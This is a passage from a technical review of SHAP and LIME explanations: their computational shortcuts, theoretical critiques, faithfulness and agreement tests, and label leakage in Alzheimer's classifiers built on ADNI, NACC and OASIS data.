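TreeSHAP handles decision trees and forests. It relies on each tree having a limited number of leaves, and additivity lets it score each tree separately. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the square of the depth. For 1,000 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of 5, this is roughly 800,000 simple steps, which a laptop finishes in well under a second.

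If the user supplies background data, TreeSHAP computes the marginal version using those rows. Otherwise, when a tree splits on an absent input, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights each by its share of the training cases. This is a rough substitute for conditional averages and can fail to capture them at all. For example, if a tree split only on word recall, the patient described earlier would get 0.5 for word recall and 0 for the other input, the same values as in the marginal version.

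The units of SHAP scores can also differ. For popular boosted-tree classifiers, the software by default explains the log-odds rather than the probability. A score of 0.7 then means that the input roughly doubled the odds, not that it added 70 percentage points to the probability.

**The partition explainer** is the usual choice for text. It groups neighbouring words into a hierarchy, divides the credit between the largest groups, then divides each group's share between its parts, and so on down to single words. This amounts to averaging only over orders that keep each group together. For four words in two pairs, that leaves 8 of the 24 orders. The results, called Owen values, can differ from the Shapley values.

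With a balanced hierarchy, the number of model runs needed grows with the square of the number of words, but by default the software stops after about 500. Words in any group it hasn't split by then share the group's score equally. In a court judgment of 2,000 words, most of the scores shown for individual words would be equal shares of a group's score. The software also usually has no set of reference texts. It replaces absent words with a placeholder instead, so the scores add up to the prediction minus the model's output for a text containing only placeholders.

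For neural networks, Lundberg and Lee also proposed Deep SHAP, which passes contributions back through the layers. It is fast because it treats the inputs as independent and the network as roughly linear.

These shortcuts can change how SHAP ranks the inputs. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compared the SHAP software's results with exact Shapley values on logical circuits small enough to calculate those values. The two almost never ranked the inputs the same way. Some of the difference may come from the background data, since the exact calculation treated every combination of inputs as equally likely. A study that reports only that it "used SHAP" omits the version, the background data and the shortcut.

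### The causal argument for marginal scores

Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the right one for explaining a model, and not just a convenient approximation. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The aim is to explain why a program produced an output, so the causes that matter are the numbers fed into it. How memory, age and disease affect one another in the patient is a separate matter.
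2. The effect of a cause is what happens when someone sets its value and leaves everything else alone. Typing a 1 into the story-recall box doesn't change the number in the word-recall box.
3. The average output after such a change, with the other inputs drawn from their usual distribution, is the marginal average.

The conditional version violates the second premise. Selecting patients with abnormal story recall also selects patients with abnormal word recall, so the score for story recall also reflects the effect of word recall. Janzing and colleagues conclude that researchers who had tried to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional averages were making it worse.

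They also ran both versions on linear models, using simulated data and motion data from smartphones, and the marginal scores had smaller errors. This is weak evidence because they measured error against the coefficient times the distance from the average. The marginal version computes that same quantity for a linear model, so the test would have favoured it even if their argument were wrong.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. That premise suits someone auditing a program, but "True to the Model or True to the Data?" argued that it does not suit a researcher studying a disease.

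### Irrelevant inputs that outscore relevant ones

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and Olivier Létoffé have made a more sweeping criticism in a series of papers since 2023, based on a definition from logic. A set of inputs is *sufficient* if fixing them at this patient's values guarantees the prediction, whatever the other inputs are. A sufficient set is *minimal* if dropping any input from it would remove that guarantee. An input is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. They assume that an irrelevant input should score zero and a relevant one should score more. They then show that SHAP can give zero to a relevant input and a higher score to an irrelevant one.

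Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give an example with only two inputs, here called A and B:

| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain has A = 1 and B = 1. When A is 1, the output is 1 regardless of B, so A is relevant and B is irrelevant. But A's score is 0 and B's is 0.25.

If all four rows are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Adding A first raises it to 1, a gain of 0.25. Adding B first raises it to 1.25, and adding A then lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. A's contributions therefore average to zero. B adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, which averages to 0.25. The inputs are independent here, so switching between the marginal and conditional versions would not change these values.

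The same thing happens with ordinary yes-or-no classifiers. In an example from *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023), the classifier returns 1 if A is 0 and exactly one of B, C and D is 1. When all four are 0, it returns 0. Changing B, C or D alone would then flip the prediction, while changing A alone would not. But A has the largest score, 0.17, against −0.12 for each of the others.

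Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four inputs. In 62% of them, an irrelevant input outscored a relevant one in at least one of the function's 16 cases. This happened in about 10% of all cases, and an irrelevant input scored highest in about 0.2%. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) proved that such functions exist for any number of inputs above two or three. The proof doesn't show how often trained models behave this way on real data, where some combinations of inputs are far more common than others.

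One reply is that "irrelevant" has a narrow meaning here. The four-input classifier does use A, because it returns 1 only when A is 0. Learning that A is 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, and A's positive score reflects this. SHAP compares a case with the whole reference population, while sufficiency concerns what would guarantee this one prediction, so an input can matter for the comparison but not for the guarantee.

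Huang and Marques-Silva answer that the criterion for irrelevance is strict. An irrelevant input appears in none of the shortest rules that guarantee the prediction, and any longer rule that includes it would work without it. They see no reason to show such an input to someone making a decision. Marques-Silva and Huang add that earlier advocates of Shapley-based explanations had promised a zero score for any input that did not influence the prediction.

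The criticism applies most strongly to how people read the charts. The longest bar shows the largest average step away from the reference population, but few clinical or legal readers are likely to read it that way. Someone who takes it to be the reason for a prediction would be wrong about A.

Another objection is that the examples are too simple. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) anticipated this and replied that nobody can compute exact Shapley values for the complex classifiers used in practice, so nobody can construct a realistic counterexample. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, have since extended the examples to models with smooth, continuous outputs. They also quote a defence of SHAP that cites its use in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations, and reply that "rigor cannot be established by popularity".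 They are right, but their examples don't show how often SHAP misleads practitioners.

### Corrected scores

Marques-Silva and colleagues blame the averages that SHAP puts into the Shapley formula, not the formula itself. They propose instead giving each group of inputs $S$ the value $v(S) = 1$ if fixing those inputs guarantees the prediction, and $v(S) = 0$ if it doesn't. With these values, A scores 1 and B scores 0 in the table above. In the example with four inputs, B, C and D score 1/3 each and A scores 0.

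This fixes the problem by changing what the scores mean. The new scores are never negative, so the chart no longer shows whether an input raised or lowered the prediction. They still don't distinguish the toy classifier that needs both words from the one that needs either word, because each word scores 1/2 in both cases.

Computing them is also hard. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that even deciding whether an input is relevant is NP-hard for very simple kinds of classifier. So unless P = NP, no score that is zero for exactly the irrelevant inputs can be computed quickly in general. The paper's software, nuSHAP, avoids this problem by checking sufficiency only against a sample, such as the training data or the altered copies that SHAP generates.

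The choice of sample raises the earlier dispute again. In the two-test example, every real patient with abnormal story recall also has abnormal word recall. If nuSHAP's sample contains only real patients, holding story recall fixed guarantees the prediction, and both tests score 0.5. If the sample also includes artificial patients whose tests disagree, word recall scores 1 and story recall scores 0. The corrected scores avoid averages, but someone still has to decide whether the sample should include impossible patients.

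Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five inputs chosen by nuSHAP and by SHAP on ten tables of data and a set of handwritten digits. They used an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top ranks. They report "essentially no correlation", but the average overlap was 0.84 for a dataset with four inputs, about 0.7 for one with six and about 0.2 for one with 42. It was zero for the digits, where each image has 784 pixels and the two methods could easily pick different neighbouring pixels from the same pen stroke. Low overlap shows that the methods disagree, which their definitions already implied, but not which one a reader should prefer.

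### Why a score can't show what a small change would do

The doctor who took SHAP scores for age as a guide to a patient's risk at 53 wanted to know what happens when one input changes. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP scores can't be relied on to answer such questions, even for small changes. The theorem needs four conditions:

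- The scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.
- If a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.
- The model is flexible enough to behave in one way near this patient and in quite another way elsewhere, as neural networks are.
- Some of the background data lies outside the neighbourhood of interest.

SHAP meets the first two conditions by design, and the others usually hold in practice. When all the conditions hold, for any behaviour near the patient and any score, there is a model that behaves that way and gets that score. A rule that uses only the scores to tell whether the model's output is rising or falling is therefore not guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

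If a model has only one input, that input's SHAP score is the prediction minus the average prediction, so its sign shows only whether the prediction is above or below average. Suppose a model uses only age, and the predicted risk is 0.5 for a 60-year-old and rises with age around 60. If the average prediction is 0.3, age scores +0.2. If the model gives higher risks to people far from 60 and the average is 0.7, age scores −0.2, even though the risk still rises with age at 60.

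Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers inferred from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. Their theorem implies that this inference is unreliable.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained models might be easier to explain than the ones in the proof. So Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and compared the scores with how the networks' output changed when one input moved by up to 10% of its range. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test. On some of the tabular datasets, simpler local methods did much better, including a form of LIME that sampled only near the case. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

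SHAP compares a patient with a population, not with a slightly altered copy of the same patient, so a defender can fairly say that it was never meant to answer this question. The theorem does not apply to linear models, or when all the background data come from cases very similar to the patient's, but the scores may still be uninformative in those situations.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) takes the opposite approach and scores groups of inputs. It shows that single-input scores can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. For the toy classifier, a single score of 0.8 for the pair "group name and 'filthy'" would show that the two inputs act together, which two separate bars of 0.40 can't show.

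Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first, then running the model on enough altered inputs to answer it directly. For example, they calculate that if there is a known limit on how fast a model's output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect a reaction to a watermark covering ten pixels of an X-ray more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Their KernelSHAP setup used 50,000 runs to explain one prediction.

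## How to test whether an explanation matches the model

Nobody can look up the correct explanation of a prediction, so researchers test explanations indirectly. They delete the inputs with the highest scores, compare the explanation with a person's reasons or another method's explanation, or repeat it under slightly different conditions. They also build artificial datasets in which they know which inputs carry information.

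### Deletion tests

If a prediction depends on certain words, deleting them should change it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, built two measures on this idea and applied them to seven collections of text:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Here $x$ is the text, $r$ is the set of words the explanation picks out, $j$ is the class the model predicted for the full text, and $m(\cdot)_j$ is the probability the model gives that class.

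Suppose a classifier gives a post a 0.90 probability of being hateful. Without the words that LIME scored highest, the probability falls to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.55. With only those words left, it is 0.80, so sufficiency is 0.10. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

LIME and SHAP score every word, so the tester has to decide how many to delete. DeYoung and colleagues averaged the results of deleting the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They also ran the test with random scores, because deleting half of a text will change most classifiers' output whichever words are removed. On film reviews, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random scores.

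The two measures can distinguish cases that looked the same in the bar charts. LIME and SHAP gave "filthy" and the group name 0.40 each, whether the toy classifier needed both words or just one of them. If the explanation is "filthy" alone and the classifier needs both words, the output falls from 0.9 to 0.1 when "filthy" is removed, and also when only "filthy" is kept, so both measures are 0.8. If either word is enough, the output stays at 0.9 in both tests, so both measures are 0.

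However, the output may drop just because deleting words leaves broken text, as with LIME's altered copies, and not because those words mattered. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds "soft" versions of both measures, which remove part of each word's numerical code in proportion to its score.

Another remedy, called ROAR (Remove and Retrain), also deletes the inputs from the training data and trains a new model. The deletions are not unusual for the new model, but it is a different model from the one being explained. If two memory tests always agree, a model retrained without one of them will use the other and be just as accurate, even if the original relied entirely on the deleted test.

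Deletion tests also favour methods that work by deletion. On six of the seven *ERASER* datasets, LIME had higher comprehensiveness than methods based on gradients (how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each input) or attention weights (which the network uses to combine words). Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, found similar results on three text tasks. For a classifier of newsgroup messages built on the language model BERT, comprehensiveness was 0.89 for Shapley values, 0.69 for LIME and at most 0.44 for the four gradient and attention methods.

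Lu and Ma conclude that Shapley values and LIME are more faithful. But their test measures how the output changes when words are removed, and a Shapley value is an average of such changes, so some advantage was almost guaranteed.

They also asked GPT-4 to pick out the words that best supported the predicted topic. GPT-4 had no access to the classifier, yet its choices scored 0.58, better than all four gradient and attention methods. The words it chose probably mattered to the classifier, since a good topic classifier relies on sensible words. But guessing which words a sensible classifier would use doesn't help to detect one that isn't sensible, and GPT-4 would have had no way to know if this classifier had relied on "Posting".

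### Overlap with human rationales

A second kind of test compares the explanation with a human annotator's rationale. Suppose the annotator marks a four-word passage, and the explanation picks a four-word passage that shares three of those words. Precision (the share of picked words that the annotator marked) and recall (the share of marked words that the explanation picked) are both 0.75, so their harmonic mean, the token F1 score, is also 0.75.

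A stricter measure, intersection over union, divides the three shared words by the five distinct words across the two passages, which gives 0.6. DeYoung and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as a match. With two shared words the ratio would be 2/6, so the explanation would get no credit, although its token F1 would still be 0.5. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues lower the score cut-off step by step and summarise precision and recall as the area under the precision-recall curve.

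All of these measure plausibility, since the annotator has never seen the classifier. If a classifier relied on the word "Posting", an explanation that correctly showed this would not overlap with any sensible rationale.

The *ERASER* results show that an explanation can score well above random on one kind of test and no better than random on the other. On a dataset of questions about the effects reported in medical trials, attention weights scored 0.506 for overlap with the rationales, against 0.014 for random scores, but their comprehensiveness was −0.002, no better than random. On a set of commonsense questions, LIME's comprehensiveness was three times that of random scores, but it overlapped less with the rationales than random scores did.

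Overlap can mislead even as a measure of plausibility. An annotator may mark the first phrase that supports the label and stop, so an explanation that picks another equally good phrase scores lower. Short texts also raise the overlap expected by chance. Lu and Ma used GPT-4 as a stand-in for an expert and report that Shapley values and LIME shared over 60% of their top four words with it. Their texts averaged seven to nine words, so four words picked at random would match about half.

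### Stability

Researchers repeat LIME on the same input, and they also check whether similar inputs get similar explanations. Dhaini and colleagues measure this as sensitivity, which is the largest change in the explanation that they can find by making a small change to the input.

Low sensitivity is usually considered good, but an explanation should change when a small change in the input changes how the model reaches its prediction. If a decision tree splits patients at age 60, a 59-year-old and a 61-year-old follow different branches, and a faithful explanation should reflect that.

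Retraining raises the same difficulty. Salih and colleagues' four heart-attack models got different SHAP rankings, possibly because the models really did work differently. The opposite result, where different models get the same explanation, is more worrying. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs in three settings:

- A faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
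- The watermark appeared on half of each.
- No picture had a watermark.

The networks in the first setting learned to use the watermark. They ranked a random dog above a random cat 92% of the time when the watermark was more common on dogs, and 79% of the time when it was equally common on both.

Clark and colleagues then applied five explanation methods, including Gradient SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks. In watermarked pictures, the methods gave the watermarked area roughly twice the average importance in all three settings. For Gradient SHAP, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 63% of the variation in the area's relative importance, while whether the network had learned from informative or uninformative watermarks explained 2%. A researcher could therefore tell almost nothing from a highlighted watermark about whether the network relied on it as a clue.

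Clark and colleagues also reversed the coding of the pixels, so that dark pixels had high values instead of bright ones, and retrained the networks. The pictures looked the same and accuracy was similar, but Gradient SHAP now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. SHAP might be right to give a watermark importance, since it covers part of the animal and may affect the output of any network, but that doesn't fit this result. Gradient SHAP could behave this way if the reference picture is all zeros, because a bright pixel is far from zero under one coding and close to it under the other. The experiment didn't include LIME, which may behave differently.

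### Differences by gender

An average score for explanation quality can hide differences between groups of people. Dhaini and colleagues tested whether explanations are equally good for texts about men and women, mostly using pairs of sentences that differed only in words such as "he" and "she". They used six methods to explain the predictions of five language models and scored the explanations on seven measures of faithfulness, complexity and sensitivity.

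Of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and run, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference between the genders. In 54.8%, the difference was also at least 0.2 standard deviations, which is small by the usual convention. SHAP showed a difference of that size in 59% of its combinations and LIME in 57%. On the faithfulness measures, which gender had the better scores depended more on the model than on the explanation method.

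Dhaini and colleagues still found the differences when they trained two models from scratch on balanced pairs, and they conclude that the explanation methods are partly responsible. The deletion tests could also be responsible. The models had to identify the gender in a sentence, and a two-option classifier may lean towards one option when no gendered word is left. If it leans towards "male", deleting "she" will change the output much more than deleting "he". Comprehensiveness would then differ by gender even if LIME found the right word every time.

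### Agreement between methods

Many practitioners run several explanation methods and hope they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the sizes of LIME and SHAP scores weren't comparable, so they compared which inputs came top, in what order and with what sign.

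Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The values below are for an invented case. One method ranks glucose first (lowers the risk), age second (raises it) and body mass index third (raises it). The other ranks glucose first (lowers it), body mass index second (raises it) and age third (lowers it).

| Measure | What it compares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top inputs in common | 1.00 |
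| Rank agreement | Top inputs in common, in the same position | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Top inputs in common, with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Top inputs with the same position and sign | 0.33 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of inputs in the same order | 0.67 |
| Rank correlation | The whole order, from −1 to 1 | 0.50 |

They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on two tabular datasets, one of news stories and one of photographs. They used enough samples for the scores to settle, so random noise can't explain much of the disagreement. On the news stories, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On the photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90.

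The figure for photographs offers limited reassurance, because both methods fitted the same kind of formula to the same image regions and so were likely to agree. Feature agreement can also be high by chance. For one of the tables, on criminal defendants, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven inputs. Two random selections of five would share 71% of their inputs on average.

A further 25 participants saw pairs of explanations for the same defendant and chose which to rely on when the two disagreed. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Of the fourteen participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven settled them by personal rules of thumb, five had no way of settling them, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. Choosing by intuition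 favours the most plausible explanation and doesn't test whether that explanation matches the model.

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. Marginal and conditional SHAP, for example, gave different scores to the two memory tests because they measure different things. Agreement is also weak evidence that the explanations match the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can adjust when they train a model, so two charts may match because developers trained the model to make them match. A developer can also build a classifier that looks harmless under both LIME and SHAP.

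### Data with known answers

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by generating the data themselves. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, describe a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. Suppose the marker reads 10 in healthy women and 12 in healthy men, and the disease adds 2 in both. Half of each sex has the disease, so a patient's sex alone doesn't help predict whether they are ill.

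But a reading of 12 could come from a sick woman or a healthy man. A model can separate them by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex and halving the result, which gives 1 for every sick patient and 0 for every healthy one. Sex is a **suppressor variable** here because it has no relationship with the outcome but helps the model by removing irrelevant variation from another input.

For a sick woman with a reading of 12, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5. The scores are:

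| Input | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP | Drop in output when the average replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker reading | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Sex | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Marginal SHAP gives all the credit to sex, because 12 is the average marker reading. The deletion test in the last column gives exactly the same result. The explanation is faithful, since this model's output depends on the entry for sex. But a doctor who concluded that women are at higher risk would be wrong. An auditor who removed sex to make the model fairer would make it less fair, because a model with only the marker reading would tend to give men higher scores.

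*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) works out the scores for a more general case with two correlated inputs. LIME, both versions of SHAP and the deletion test all gave the suppressor a nonzero score. Looking only at the largest scores doesn't solve the problem, because the suppressor's coefficient can be more than twice that of the informative input.

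In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that an explanation method should give importance only to inputs that have a statistical relationship with the outcome. They add that suppression can be a stable feature of the data, so a method may highlight the same suppressor every time, and users may become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

This requirement concerns domain validity more than faithfulness. Someone who only wants a list of the numbers a program uses would want it to include sex. Haufe and colleagues reply that such a list is less useful than it seems, because it doesn't show whether the model exploits sex or cancels out its effect. The auditor's mistake suggests they are right, at least when the list is meant to guide a decision.

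For a 2021 benchmark, Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 small images each. Some pixels carried information about the class, and others, called suppressors, only shared noise with those pixels. The classifiers became almost perfectly accurate as the signal grew stronger. LIME's scores, averaged over many images, ranked an informative pixel above an uninformative one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. SHAP did moderately well. *EXACT* (2024), a platform for running tests of this kind, also reports that explanation methods highlight suppressor pixels.

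The best results came from methods that use the training data as well as the model. One of them, Pattern, scores an input by how closely it varies with the model's output across all cases. In the marker example, half of the men and half of the women get an output of 1, so sex scores zero. But Pattern describes the whole dataset, so it gives every patient the same explanation. According to Haufe and colleagues, newer variants extend the idea to non-linear models and single predictions.

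Artificial data are simpler than medical records or court judgments, so an explanation method that passes a test on them may still fail in practice. *FADO* (2026), which introduces a method for estimating causal effects, compromises by simulating an outcome from real columns of data and adding decoy columns that have no effect on it. One type of decoy is a leak, a column calculated from the outcome itself. A classifier would rely heavily on such a column, so a faithful explanation should give it a high score even though it has no causal effect.

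## Dementia detection from clinical records and brain scans

Studies of dementia detection mostly use a few shared collections of patient records. The labels are clinicians' diagnoses, which are often based on the same tests that researchers give a classifier as input.

### The data and the labels

The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), launched in 2003, follows volunteers over several years with brain scans, laboratory tests and memory tests. The National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC) pools records from research centres across the United States, and in March 2025 it held 195,196 visits by 53,318 people. The Open Access Series of Imaging Studies (OASIS) contains brain scans with a short clinical record for each person. Many researchers download OASIS tables, or sets of scan images, from the data-sharing website Kaggle.

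The models usually classify a person as having normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment (a decline in memory or thinking that leaves daily life mostly intact) or Alzheimer's disease. Typical inputs are age, sex, education, test scores, the volumes of brain regions and how many copies the person has of APOE4, a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's. One common test is the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a short set of questions scored out of 30.

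The clinical diagnoses used as labels are uncertain. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that diagnosis in living patients detects 71–87% of Alzheimer's cases and correctly rules the disease out in 44–71% of people without it. A classifier that is 98% accurate on such labels predicts clinicians' diagnoses very well, but it may repeat their mistakes.

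### What the 2024 review found

The review by Vimbi and colleagues lists 23 studies that explain Alzheimer's classifiers with LIME or SHAP. Five used LIME, 15 used SHAP and three used both. Two of the three that used both are the same paper, which the journal put online in 2022 and formally published in 2023, so the list contains 22 distinct studies.

None of these studies had medical experts judge the explanations. When a study reports that a chart agrees with clinical knowledge, the researchers have usually compared it with what they had read about the disease. Vimbi and colleagues add that researchers often rely on intuition to decide whether an explanation is sound.

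The paper that appears twice is *Explanation-Driven HCI Model to Examine the Mini-Mental State for Alzheimer's Disease* (2023), by Loveleen Gaur and colleagues. According to the review by Vimbi and colleagues, its LIME and SHAP rankings did not correlate at all. The reviewers worry that such conflicts will undermine clinicians' trust in the predictions as well as the explanations. The two methods often disagree on other data too, so the disagreement doesn't show that either was wrong. But a clinician who saw only one of the charts would not have known that the other ranked the inputs differently.

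### A rating that gives away the diagnosis

A clinician produces a Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR) by interviewing the patient and someone who knows them well, then rating the patient in six areas, including memory, orientation and judgement. The global rating is 0 for no dementia, 0.5 for very mild, 1 for mild, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe. A finer version, the Sum of Boxes, adds up the six ratings.

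ADNI used the CDR to sort its volunteers. Its original entry rules required a rating of 0 for healthy controls, 0.5 for mild cognitive impairment, and 0.5 or 1 for Alzheimer's. Including the CDR among a classifier's inputs therefore causes **label leakage**, because the rating already reveals much of the diagnosis the classifier is supposed to predict.

In *Early Detection of Alzheimer’s Disease Using Explainable Machine Learning on Clinical Biomarkers*, Hashmi (2026) trained a boosted-tree classifier on the first visits of 1,641 ADNI volunteers, using eight inputs, including two versions of the CDR. It was 94.3% accurate on 247 people held back from training. The SHAP figures below are averages of absolute values.

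| | Normal | Mild impairment | Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 608 | 767 | 266 |
| Average global CDR (standard deviation) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.5 (0.1) | 1.0 (0.3) |
| SHAP, global CDR | 2.218 | 1.417 | 0.077 |
| SHAP, CDR Sum of Boxes | 0.639 | 0.322 | 1.117 |
| SHAP, MMSE | under 0.1 | 0.463 | 0.942 |

The second row shows that there was little to learn. Labelling 0 as "normal" and 0.5 as "mild impairment" would correctly classify nearly everyone in the first two groups, who make up 84% of the sample.

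Hashmi takes the SHAP results as support for the model's clinical validity. The scores are probably faithful, since the classifier very likely depends on the CDR. They should also be stable, because almost any classifier trained on these inputs would use the same shortcut, and they are plausible, because dementia specialists know the CDR. But all they show about Alzheimer's is that people whom clinicians rated as impaired tended to be diagnosed as impaired.

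Even the differences between the columns are hard to interpret. The global CDR scores only 0.077 for Alzheimer's, but it could still be closely related to the disease, because the Sum of Boxes comes from the same six ratings and overlapping inputs can lower each other's scores.

Hashmi also suggests that the global CDR alone may be enough for busy primary-care doctors to decide whom to refer. But someone has to carry out interviews to get a CDR score, and by the time they have one, they have already judged whether the patient has dementia.

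The same problem probably explains the most striking result in the review. Gaur and colleagues compared five classifiers:

| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80.87% |
| Support vector machine | 85.8% |
| k-nearest neighbour | 87.24% |
| Neural network | 91.94% |
| Decision tree | 100% |

The review has two entries for Gaur and colleagues' paper, and only one of them lists "clinical dementia" among its ten inputs. Those ten inputs match the columns of an OASIS table on Kaggle, and the paper cites a Kaggle page on dementia prediction. OASIS defines dementia by the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR), where 0 means no dementia and 0.5 or more means at least very mild dementia. If Gaur and colleagues kept the CDR as an input and predicted the diagnosis supplied with the table, a decision tree could classify nearly everyone correctly by testing whether the rating was above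 0.

The ranking of the classifiers fits this account. A decision tree can use one column and ignore the rest, whereas k-nearest neighbour compares patients on all ten columns, so the less useful ones make its predictions less accurate. Repeated visits may also have raised accuracy, since the OASIS table covers 373 visits by only 150 people. Specialists often misdiagnose dementia, so perfect accuracy is a reason to look for a leak.

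At least two other studies in the review list the CDR Sum of Boxes among their main inputs. It also appears outside the review, in *Convolutional neural network based data interpretable framework for Alzheimer’s treatment planning*, where a variant of LIME ranked it, as "clinical dementia", among the most important factors for patients with dementia.

Researchers can avoid the leak by leaving such scores out, but accuracy may fall sharply. In *Predicting early Alzheimer's with blood biomarkers and clinical features*, the best models that used blood markers without cognitive scores were 65% and 67% accurate. Age had the largest SHAP score, and PET scan measures of the brain's glucose use and its build-up of the protein amyloid also ranked high. Although these models are less accurate, their SHAP charts are more likely to show something about the disease.

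### Low scores for APOE and sex

A low importance score can be as misleading as a high one. *In-depth insights into Alzheimer's disease by using explainable machine learning approach* (Bogdanovic, Eftimov and Simjanoska, 2022) used SHAP to test hypotheses about the disease itself, including that a person's sex affects their risk and that APOE4 is a decisive factor in the diagnosis.

They trained a boosted-tree model on ADNI data. Its 13 inputs included the CDR Sum of Boxes, memory tests, brain volumes and PET scans. The Sum of Boxes had by far the largest influence, while APOE4 and sex had very little. According to Vimbi and colleagues, the study concluded that neither sex is predisposed to Alzheimer's and that APOE isn't decisive for the diagnosis.

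ADNI's own genetic data show a strong link between APOE4 and the disease. Tinauer and colleagues list the genotypes of the ADNI volunteers in their study, leaving out those whose genotype was unknown:

| | Alzheimer's | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| People with a known genotype | 146 | 188 |
| At least one copy of APOE4 | 99 (68%) | 55 (29%) |
| Two copies of APOE4 | 29 (20%) | 5 (3%) |

The odds of being in the Alzheimer's group were about 16 times as high for people with two copies of APOE4 as for people with two copies of APOE3, the common variant. For people with one copy of each, they were nearly four times as high. The numbers of people are small and the volunteers may not be typical, but the pattern agrees with Bogdanovic and colleagues' introduction, which describes APOE4 carriers as having a much higher risk.

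The gene can be strongly linked to dementia and still get a tiny score. Suppose 60 of 100 carriers have dementia, compared with 20 of 100 non-carriers, so carriers are three times as likely to be ill. A clinician has rated everyone correctly, and a model predicts dementia from the rating alone. The model is right every time, but marginal SHAP gives the gene a score of exactly zero because the model doesn't use it.

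The ADNI model was in much the same position. APOE4 appears to raise the risk partly by increasing the build-up of amyloid in the brain. If a model already has the amyloid scan, the size of the hippocampus (a region central to memory), the memory scores and the CDR, the gene adds little to its prediction of the current diagnosis. The gene would be much more useful for estimating the risk of a healthy 50-year-old, whose other measurements may still be normal.

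The conclusion that APOE is not decisive is defensible if "decisive" means able to settle a diagnosis, since about a third of the patients in the table carry no copy of APOE4 and nearly a third of the controls carry at least one. But this doesn't show that the gene is unimportant in the disease.

The conclusion about sex is weaker still. To find out whether women are at higher risk, researchers need to know what share of women and of men in the population become ill. ADNI recruited its patients, so the balance of women and men among them partly reflects who volunteered. In the sample used by Tinauer and colleagues, 91 of the 159 Alzheimer's patients were men, although the disease is more common among women.

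A measurement can also predict decline better in one sex than in the other, which a single average score for "sex" can hide. Sarica, Pelagi and colleagues (2024), in *Sex Differences in Conversion Risk from Mild Cognitive Impairment to Alzheimer's Disease*, therefore trained separate models for men and women and compared their SHAP explanations, which can reveal such differences.

### Consistent explanations in the NACC data

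In *Enhancing SHAP Explainability for Diagnostic and Prognostic ML Models in Alzheimer's Disease*, Guillén and Frias-Martinez (2026) tried to find a way to measure the quality of explanations. They trained four models on NACC data to identify a person's current diagnosis and four to predict their condition four years after the first visit. In each set, one model distinguished between normal cognition, mild impairment and Alzheimer's, and the other three each distinguished between two of these groups.

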